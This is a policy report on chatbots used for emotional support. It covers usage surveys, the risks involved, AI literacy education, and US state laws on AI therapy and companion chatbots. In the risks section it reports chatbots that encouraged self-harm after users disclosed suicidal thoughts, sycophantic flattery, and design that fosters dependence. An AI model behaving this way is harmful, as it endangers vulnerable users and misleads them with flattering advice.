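# Rules and AI literacy programmes for the safe use of chatbots in emotional support: proposals and evidence

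## Chatbots as emotional support, and how rules and education are meant to make them safer

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. An early one, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist in 1966 by picking out keywords and returning scripted replies, according to *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever the user writes. They can keep up a long, fluent and apparently sympathetic conversation about almost anything, and many people now use them for emotional support, such as comfort, advice on personal troubles, or company. Several deaths after such conversations, and a wider worry about dependence, have led legislatures to regulate chatbots and educators to teach people how they work.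 The rules mostly try to change the chatbots themselves. It is much less clear that teaching people to use them differently works, since people often know a good deal about a risk and carry on as before.

### How many people, and how often

The best figures for American adults come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, mostly to look things up or to do their jobs. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five said they got emotional support from them, about twice the share of adults overall (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). Pew asked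 whether people *ever* do this, so the one in ten includes people who tried it once as well as people who do it every night.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey from autumn 2025, found that 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, which also asked about frequency. It found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in a similar survey with slightly different wording a year earlier. More than half of these users hardly ever did so, while another 26.3% did so at least monthly, 10.8% at least weekly, and 5.8% daily or almost daily.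 The daily or almost daily users make up about 1% of the whole age range, but this estimate is imprecise because it rests on perhaps ten respondents. Still, it suggests that the heavy users who appear in lawsuits and news reports are a small minority of those who have tried chatbots for this purpose.

Other surveys report much higher figures, but most of them measure something different. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counted 27% of American internet users as "AI companion users", but its definition included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months, as two thirds of the group had. Some surveys count only AI users, which makes the share larger. Pew's tenth of all adults, for example, is about a fifth of chatbot users. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study of AI users in which the share rose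 to almost half among those in severe psychological distress. For teenagers, Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a survey that found 18% using AI for "personal and relational support", a broader phrase than Pew's. Figures from outside the United States are rougher. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, gives 37% of adults in the United Kingdom and 28% of an Australian community sample, but notes that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist.

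Estimates of how often chatbots are used for mental health depend heavily on the definition. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.9%, some 23 times as many, contained some mental health content. These are shares of conversations and cannot be compared with shares of people, but survey estimates also depend on the definition used.

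### Three kinds of product

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are conversational AIs built for any task. Companion chatbots maintain a human-like relationship with the user over many conversations. Character.AI offers customisable characters, and Replika is marketed as a friend without judgment or drama. Purpose-built wellness apps are a third kind. Wysa guides users towards mindfulness exercises and journaling prompts, and has a button that connects them to crisis services. Woebot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Its maker now offers it only through health care providers, employers and similar partners. Wellness apps may follow scripts written by clinicians, which makes them more predictable but more limited than a language model that generates its own replies.

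Sources disagree about whether the law should take these differences into account. Wei (2025), a psychiatrist, told a congressional hearing that it is useful to distinguish three categories of chatbot relevant to mental health, each with its own benefits and risks. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, concluded that the distinction between companions and other chatbots used for company is not meaningful for policy, because the harms stem from the underlying technology and from design features that all these products can share. It also cited British research in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a product marketed for companionship.

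In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that most people who come to rely on chatbots for emotional support do not set out to do so. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, vent about the colleague it is addressed to, and get a warm reply. If this is the usual route, rules that cover only companion apps will miss most of the behaviour they are meant to address, as will lessons aimed at people considering such apps. The argument draws partly on an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, who are not typical users, so the claim about "most people" should be treated with some caution. There is stronger evidence that much of this emotional support use takes place on general-purpose chatbots.

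### What users report, and what can go wrong

Users mostly describe the experience favourably. In the survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, 91.7% of those who had asked for advice called it helpful, though only a quarter called it *very* helpful. About half of Elon University's companion users agreed that talking to AI made them feel better when stressed or upset, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. Chatbots are available at any hour, cost little or nothing, and let users confide without telling another person. Beyond testimonials, the Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 study in which companion chatbots brought momentary reductions in loneliness over a week. Longer follow-up is scarce and less encouraging. In one study that JCOTS reviewed, chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions improved symptoms of depression and anxiety at two months, but the benefit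 was negligible by three months.

Against this stand five risks that recur in nearly every proposal for rules or lessons.

The most serious risk is a missed crisis, in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts and the chatbot responds badly. JCOTS describes an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. Because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, these percentages don't measure how often typical conversations go wrong, but they do show that the failure has happened repeatedly. Two deaths have strongly influenced the political debate. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after what his mother's lawsuit alleges was a romantic attachment to a Character.AI persona. Adam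 Raine, aged 16, died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose product.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It arises partly because training rewards the answers that human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. Of the companion users Elon University surveyed, 35% said that their chatbot at times agreed with them too much. Sycophancy also makes evidence of benefit harder to interpret. As McBain and colleagues point out about their survey of young people, users may rate advice as helpful because it was flattering.

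Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot in order to cope with feelings, with distress when it is unavailable. It belongs to a wider problem, overreliance, which is depending on a chatbot where it is unreliable or where the user needs human help. With factual tasks one can say when reliance has gone too far, namely when the answer was wrong and the user accepted it anyway. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, observe that emotional support has no such test, and they look instead for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. In 114 conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, they found at least one behaviour of this sort in 63.2% and visible harm in 10.5%. The gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat every sign of attachment as an injury. Milder shifts may be commoner. Shi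 and colleagues report a 28-day study of 981 people in which those who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters for five minutes a day ended with a 10.3% lower preference for taking such matters to a human, while people who discussed impersonal topics barely changed. These were stated preferences, and nobody checked whom the participants later confided in. (Later experiments bear on whether particular design choices cause dependence.)

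One worry is that people will delay care by turning to a chatbot instead of a doctor, a therapist or a parent who would have noticed something. This is plausible because 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. One of Elon University's respondents valued AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action", but the absence of action is what alarms clinicians. The survey of young people also found that those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to have consulted a chatbot (27.7%, against 19.2% overall). Some apparently use chatbots in addition to care, though a survey taken at one moment cannot show how many others put off seeking it.

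The last risk is loss of privacy. A chatbot can remember its user because the company stores what the user writes, and people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Many users confide even though they doubt that their conversations are private. Among the companion users Elon University surveyed, 73% said they were open and honest in their conversations, but only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that these were confidential.

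### Two theories of change

Rules change the product or limit its availability. A legislature can ban companies from offering AI therapy, keep minors away from certain chatbots, or require providers to have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Users don't need to know about a rule for it to work.

Education is meant to make chatbots safer by changing how people use them. AI literacy is the knowledge and skills needed to understand, judge and use AI systems sensibly. The case for teaching it as a protection depends on a chain of effects. Users first learn something about how chatbots behave. This knowledge leads to calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what a system can and cannot do, so users may come to trust a chatbot more or less than before. They then form different intentions, such as taking a serious worry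 to a person, and finally act on them.

A class on AI can fail to change a student's behaviour at four points, as a hypothetical example shows. A twenty-year-old student living away from home asks a general-purpose chatbot to soften a message to her flatmate after a quarrel. The reply is kind, and within two months she is talking to the chatbot most nights. Her university then gives her an hour's class on AI. If the class covers invented references and plagiarism but not sycophancy, she learns nothing relevant to those conversations. If it does cover sycophancy, she may be able to explain that the program favours agreeable answers and still trust it, because sixty nights of feeling understood outweigh one slide and her own conversations feel different. If her trust does fall, she may still see no reason to plan anything else, because the counselling service has a six-week wait, her friends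 are asleep, and a lesson cannot supply an alternative. Finally, she may sincerely resolve to ring her sister next time, but open the app instead when she is miserable at two in the morning. Psychologists call this difference between what people say they will do and what they then do the intention-behaviour gap.

Rules can also fail to protect someone who uses a chatbot for emotional support. A law on companion chatbots may not cover the product they use, and a crisis protocol may not be triggered by a despairing remark phrased as a joke. A ban might take away a bad source of comfort when they have no other.

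Some measures belong to both theories. A disclosure is a notice that the user is dealing with an AI and not a person, and a boundary warning is a statement that the chatbot cannot replace diagnosis, therapy or emergency help. The law can require a company to display either one, but a notice makes users safer only if they read it, believe it and behave differently. A disclosure law therefore depends on the same steps as a classroom lesson, though a notice has less time to start them.

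Survey results hint that people may use chatbots for emotional support even if they think doing so is harmful. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, compared with 39% of all adults, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. The age group that uses chatbots most for emotional support is therefore more pessimistic than the general public about one such use. However, the young adults who hold this view may not be the ones who use chatbots for support, and averages for the age group can't show whether they are.

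### Terms for reading the experiments

Researchers prefer to test a lesson or warning with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives it. With enough participants, the groups are otherwise similar on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the lesson or warning. In a survey, people who know more about AI may also be older, richer or less lonely, and those differences could explain the result. Many trials measure their results with a vignette, a short description of an imagined situation ("You have felt low for three weeks...") followed by questions about what the participant would do. Vignettes are cheap and let researchers study suicidal distress without endangering anyone, but they measure intentions rather than behaviour. In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, which makes it harder to try many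 comparisons and publish only the one that came out well.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within the groups vary:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

Suppose students who took a class rate their trust in a chatbot's advice at an average of 4.1 on a seven-point scale, students who did not take it average 4.6, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.25. Then *d* = (4.1 − 4.6) / 1.25 = −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.4 means that about 66% of the taught students fall below the average of the untaught, compared with 50% if the class had no effect, though the two groups still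 overlap heavily.

An effect size (*d*) applies only to the outcome measured, and effects shrink as they pass from knowledge to trust, intention and then behaviour. In a hypothetical case where a course raises knowledge by a large *d* of 0.8 and each later step passes on half of the change, trust moves by 0.4, intention by 0.2 and behaviour by 0.1. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect, a trial needs about 25 people in each group if the effect is 0.8, but nearly 1,600 if it is 0.1. A study large enough to show that a course taught people something can therefore be far too small to show whether it changed their behaviour.

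## State laws on AI therapy in the United States

American states decide who may practise as a psychologist, counsellor or social worker, and since 2025 several have extended this power to software. AI therapy laws cover AI that offers mental health treatment or that a company presents as a mental health professional. Tobey, Carr and Atleson count at least eight such laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed theirs in 2025, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont, though Delaware's is a doubtful case. Colorado now has one too. The laws regulate companies and professionals, so people do not break them by telling a chatbot about their troubles.

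State legislators disagree about what is wrong with AI therapy. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, regardless of what a company calls its software. Tennessee prohibits only presenting the software as a professional. Utah lets companies sell mental health chatbots if they tell users they are dealing with AI and do not share what users write.

### Therapy as work for people

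Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) forbids anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service meant to diagnose, treat or "improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have had similar problems, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

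Licensed professionals in Illinois may still use AI, but mostly for paperwork. It can handle appointments and billing, keep therapy notes, look for patterns in anonymised data and find referrals, and the professional remains fully responsible for the results. Before recording or transcribing a session for AI to process, a therapist must get the client's written consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count. AI may not detect emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own, and the professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts. It also may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, which the act defines to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. A therapist therefore cannot give a client a chatbot for comfort between sessions, although the client can get similar comfort from ChatGPT at home.

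The wording of the Illinois law does not make clear how far the ban reaches beyond apps sold as therapy. The word "improve" is broad, since a conversation that lifts someone's mood improves their mental health in the everyday sense. But the ban applies only if the company provides the service for that purpose, and the exemption for self-help depends on what a product claims to be. A general-purpose chatbot therefore probably falls outside the ban unless its maker promotes it as therapy.

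Rhode Island and Vermont adopted looser versions of the same basic design in June 2026. The House version of Rhode Island's law, the *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), drops "improve" and covers only services to diagnose or treat. It exempts approved research and tools cleared by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A professional who already has a treatment relationship with a patient may let AI communicate with that patient and must oversee how the patient uses it, but is not responsible for the vendor's algorithms. Unlike the Illinois act, the bill also covers clients who already use a chatbot. When a client mentions this, the therapist may offer guidance and is responsible for discussing the software's limits and risks. The ban therefore includes a small amount of AI literacy teaching, given by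 someone who knows the client.

Vermont's Act 156, *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), bars companies from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Its list of professionals includes peer support providers and unlicensed psychotherapists, so the Act mainly distinguishes human providers from machines rather than sorting providers by licence. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve the services, and may prescribe or recommend FDA-authorised products.

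The Vermont act defines mental health services as working through therapeutic communications *and* therapeutic decisions, and a therapeutic decision as the final determination about a diagnosis or treatment. Read literally, this definition excludes a chatbot that consoles and advises but never makes such a determination. The legislature may return to the subject, since the state's AI advisory council must give it a report with recommendations by 15 January 2027.

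Maine and Colorado have similar bans. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed on 13 April 2026, adds sections to the laws governing several professions. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, and Colorado, from 12 August 2026, prohibits AI therapy chatbots and restricts how psychotherapy providers use AI.

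### Bans on posing as a professional

Tennessee's SB 1580 prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). The ban concerns what a company claims about its software, so a company that drops the claim can go on offering the same conversations. Idaho passed a similar ban at about the same time, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

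Nevada's law is similar but goes further. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids AI providers from stating or implying that a system can provide professional mental health care, or that any part of it, including an avatar, is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also forbids them from making available a system "specifically programmed" to provide care that would count as professional if a person provided it, so changing such a system's label is not enough to comply. The law exempts self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care, and some companies will presumably try to fit their apps into that exemption.

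Nevada is also strict with professionals. They may not use AI in providing care directly to a patient, only for administrative tasks, and they must check the accuracy of any AI-generated session notes. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of school counsellors, psychologists or social workers. (The state must also publish guidance for the public on using AI safely, which belongs with the literacy programmes.)

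Delaware's place on the list is questionable if Tobey and colleagues mean the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code*, formerly HB 191. The act prevents a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from holding a nursing licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act, in force since 23 April 2026, also covers physicians and physician assistants and reserves all these professional titles for humans. It might stop an app from calling itself a physician, but it does not ban therapy by chatbot.

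### Utah's conditions

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, regulates "mental health chatbots", which the other states mostly try to keep off the market. A chatbot meets Utah's definition if it uses generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist, and if its supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. The definition excludes scripted programs, such as guided meditations, and tools that only match people with human therapists.

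Utah requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI and not a human before the user can access its features, at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks. Someone who opens the app every night may therefore never see the notice again after signing up, unless she asks. Occasional users keep seeing it, although they probably need repeated notices least, if such notices help at all.

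The privacy rules bar a supplier from selling or sharing what users write, or health information that identifies them, with a few exceptions, such as a doctor's request to which the user has consented. The supplier may show advertisements in the conversation only if it labels them and discloses any sponsorship, and it may not use a person's messages to choose which products to advertise to them. For example, an app could not use a user's message about sleeplessness to choose an advertisement for sleeping pills.

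Utah also gives suppliers a defence against claims of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law if they filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, provide for a real-time response to an acute risk of physical harm, put users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit, and ensure that users understand what the chatbot can and cannot do. The supplier must also test that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. This standard is demanding because somebody would first have to measure the risk of ordinary therapy. Suppliers that do not want the defence can skip these steps. They must still give users the required notices, protect their privacy and advertise honestly, but HB 452 does not require them to have a crisis protocol.

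### Dates and penalties

The dates and penalties below come from the statutes, with a few exceptions. The date the Illinois bill became law comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). The Rhode Island date comes from Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Becker's gives 1 January 2027, which is when the state's separate companion chatbot law takes effect. For Maine, the dates given by Becker's and the law firm Orrick are two weeks apart.

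| State and bill | In force from | Enforcement and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | 7 May 2025 | Division of Consumer Protection: $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for disobeying an order; courts can also make a company give up its gains |
| Nevada, AB 406 | 1 July 2025 | State health officials can sue for $15,000 per violation; licensing boards discipline professionals |
| Illinois, HB 1806 | 1 August 2025 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation: $10,000 per violation, after a hearing |
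| Vermont, H.816 | 17 June 2026 | Attorney general and private parties, under the consumer protection act; professionals also face discipline |
| Rhode Island, S 2197 | 22 June 2026 | Executive Office of Health and Human Services investigates; the House version has penalties only for breaches of confidentiality |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | 1 July 2026 | Private parties can sue |
| Maine, LD 2082 | 14 or 29 July 2026 | Unfair trade practice law |

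These maximums are hard to interpret because the Illinois, Nevada and Utah acts do not define what counts as one violation. A $10,000 fine for each forbidden app would be a minor expense for a large company, but $10,000 for every user in Illinois would put it out of business. Private lawsuits could matter more in Tennessee and Vermont, where an injured user can sue without waiting for an official to act.

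### A student with panic attacks

Suppose a student starts having panic attacks. She describes one to a general-purpose chatbot, which explains what panic is and suggests a breathing exercise. A week later she installs an app advertised as "your AI therapist". With no human professional involved, the app tells her that she has panic disorder and sets her a six-week treatment programme.

In Illinois, a company that offers an app as a therapist breaks the law both by advertising therapy and by providing it. The company also breaks the law on both counts in Vermont, where the app meets even the narrow definition of therapy because it has decided on a diagnosis and a treatment. Rhode Island also forbids the app unless the FDA has cleared it, though the House version includes no fine for offering it. In Nevada, the company breaks two rules, one by calling the app a therapist and the other by programming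 it to treat the user.

If the company renames the app "Panic Coach" and removes every claim to be a professional, but leaves the software alone, the app no longer breaks Tennessee's law. It still breaks Nevada's, unless the company can persuade a court that it is a self-help product. It also still breaks Illinois's, because the company is providing a service to treat the student. Utah allows the app under either name, but the company must tell the student that the app is AI, and may not sell her account of the attacks or use it to choose advertisements for her.

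All of these laws are much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Nevada's law on products would require that the maker built it specifically to treat panic, which it did not, and the maker does not advertise it as a therapist. Even if the chatbot claimed to be a qualified counsellor, Nevada would have to show that the company had knowingly caused or programmed it to do so. Utah's definition comes closest to covering it, because it takes into account what a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can do. Plenty of reasonable people believe that a general-purpose chatbot can help them manage anxiety, so a regulator could argue that it must carry Utah's notices too. Its maker would reply that discussing panic with a chatbot that is also used for recipes and essay plans is not much like talking to a therapist.

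### The dispute over banning AI therapy

California nearly joined the states with bans. In April 2026, Senator Steve Padilla's bill covered psychotherapy through AI in general, according to the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026). The version that passed banned therapy provided by a companion chatbot and let professionals use AI only for limited support, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. For example, AI could score a mental health questionnaire, but interpreting the score required professional judgment, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The Assembly approved the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) does not give his reasons.

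Supporters of the bans often begin by arguing that AI therapy deceives people. In the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025), Hernandez, a state representative, compares it to a patient with stomach pain being diagnosed by someone only pretending to have medical training. The Colorado Senate Democrats' press release *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law* includes a similar warning that people can mistake chatbots for legitimate therapy. These are good reasons to forbid passing a chatbot off as a therapist, which Tennessee does in a single sentence, but they do not show why a state should also forbid an app whose maker says openly that it is a machine and has no licence.

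The case for the wider ban rests on judgment and accountability. Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's bill, told legislators that the core tasks of therapy depend on a professional's training, experience and ethical judgment, the Sun Journal reports. In her testimony to the Maine Legislature, she also defended putting the rules under the existing licensing boards, which already hold professionals to account. Unlike a therapist, an app that mishandles a suicidal client has no licence to lose. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers makes a similar complaint about platforms that sell "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Truthful labels would not address the risk of wrong information or mishandled crises. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, who heads the California Behavioral Health Association, warned that chatbots could cause both,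 according to So (2026) in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*.

Some supporters also have jobs to protect. According to So, Padilla presented SB 903 partly as a way to keep AI from replacing licensed professionals, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers backed it. The union had already complained to state regulators that Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, was using an automated algorithm to sort mental health patients. This interest in the outcome may help to explain why the bills spend so much space on what clinics may do with AI, though it does not make the safety argument wrong.

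TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected to those restrictions on clinics. Its California director, Robert Boykin, said that every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers and that SB 903 would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients get care sooner. He was talking about intake and screening, not chatbots that treat people by themselves. A legislature could meet much of his objection by giving professionals more freedom to use AI, as Rhode Island did, and still ban unsupervised chatbots.

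Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the ban could prematurely deny Nevadans a safe and effective new treatment. Calling the treatment effective overstates the present evidence, since the benefits in the study that JCOTS reviewed did not last. The argument that the ban is premature is stronger, because the Illinois and Nevada acts have no exception for approved research or FDA-cleared products. Vermont and Rhode Island allow both, so a chatbot shown to work could reach patients there.

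Bans on AI therapy could also push users towards general-purpose chatbots. If the AI therapist disappears from the app store, the student still has panic attacks, and she may well return to the general-purpose chatbot. Kuhn's and Harvey's worries about judgment and crises apply to that chatbot too, but the therapy bans hardly affect it. In Utah she might instead have used an app that licensed therapists had helped to develop, if its maker had accepted the state's bargain. Few people may be in her position, however. If therapy apps are as rarely used for emotional support as companion products were in the British research that JCOTS cited, banning them would not displace or protect many people. Comparing Illinois with its neighbours before and after August 2025 could show whether many users switched, but the comparison would have to count therapy apps and general-purpose chatbots separately,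 because switching between them would not change the total.

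## Companion chatbot laws: disclosure, crisis protocols and limits for minors

Laws on companion chatbots cover more chatbots than the therapy laws because coverage depends on how a chatbot behaves, not only on whether its maker sells it as treatment. New York passed the first in May 2025, and California followed in October. Both laws mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to refer anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis service. In autumn 2026, both states also began to restrict what chatbots may say to users under 18.

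### The first two laws

New York's law applies to an "AI companion", a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, whether romantic or friendly. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a system counts as a companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts customer service bots, internal business systems, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can therefore argue that the law doesn't cover it, either because it is sold as a tool for work or because it doesn't ask about feelings until the user brings them up.

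California's SB 243 is harder to avoid. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and chats warmly when they want it to probably qualifies, whatever its maker intended. The law exempts chatbots for customer service and other narrow business uses, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

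The two states also differ on who gets a disclosure. In New York every user must get one at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and a reminder at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires a disclosure to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, which few people would do with an app that has "AI" in its name. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose, and every three hours it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Three hours is a long time. The twenty-year-old student who talks to a chatbot most nights, for perhaps forty minutes, would see one notice an evening in New York, if the law applies to her chatbot at all, and never a reminder. In California she might see nothing. (Experiments on whether reminders work come later.)

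New York and California both prohibit companies from offering a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. In New York, the protocol must include "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a message referring the user to a service such as 988, the national crisis line. In California, it must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. Neither law specifies how accurately a chatbot must detect these thoughts, so a system that recognises "I want to kill myself" but misses "everyone would be better off without me" might still count as a reasonable effort.

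From July 2027 California companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. New York requires no reports. The California reports must describe the company's protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, without any information about individual users. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis, if the company has more users, or if its software gets better at detecting crises. Companies do not have to report how many cases the software missed or whether users contacted the crisis services.

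Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go into a suicide prevention fund. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue drew attention because the damages could be large. But a plaintiff must connect an injury to the violation, and proving that a missing three-hour reminder caused a breakdown would be difficult.

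### Twelve states

By September 2026 twelve states had companion chatbot laws, which Tobey and colleagues compared. Hawaii's law and the first two were already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. All twelve laws require disclosure and a crisis protocol with referral, but they otherwise differ considerably.

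Most of these laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses, so their laws are much more likely to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Washington has the strictest disclosure rule because it requires companies to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, adult or child.

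By that date, ten of the twelve, all except New York and Rhode Island, had imposed extra duties on companies to protect minors. These duties generally include blocking sexual content, preventing manipulation that keeps a child engaged or dependent, and giving parents some control. In most states they apply when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18, which gives companies some reason to avoid finding out users' ages. Colorado and Georgia address this by requiring companies to estimate users' ages with commercially reasonable methods, although Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features.

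Oregon has the most demanding crisis protocol. Like Colorado and Georgia, it requires an additional step for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. It alone requires the company to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how to respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. Involving clinicians at this point is sensible, since someone who has ignored one referral may well ignore a second. Hawaii's law and SB 243 both require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, although Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii's as the only law besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice.

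Elsewhere, companies usually have to take reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies to minors. Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer a minor a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is *capable* of certain harmful interactions, which include offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Language models can produce almost anything if a user pushes hard enough, so in one sense nearly every harmful reply is foreseeable. A company whose filters stop 999 such replies in 1,000 would have a good defence under a reasonable-measures rule, but in Connecticut the one that gets through might be enough to bar the company from offering the chatbot to minors, depending on how courts interpret "foreseeable".

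Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act on 29 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). Operators' main duties begin on 1 January 2027 and annual reporting begins in July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking*. The act also prohibits rewards that encourage minors to keep chatting and features that simulate emotional dependence. In August the attorney general proposed rules to clarify these obligations, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, asked the state to exclude general-purpose productivity tools and coding assistants, arguing that the act is about companion chatbots. That exclusion would narrow the act considerably, since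 students and office workers also confide in such tools.

### From notices to design limits

Newsom signed California's second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions. Companies must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. For apps, they will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system, which is only as accurate as the age entered when the account was set up. For chatbots in a web browser, the proposed regulations allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own claim to be an adult.

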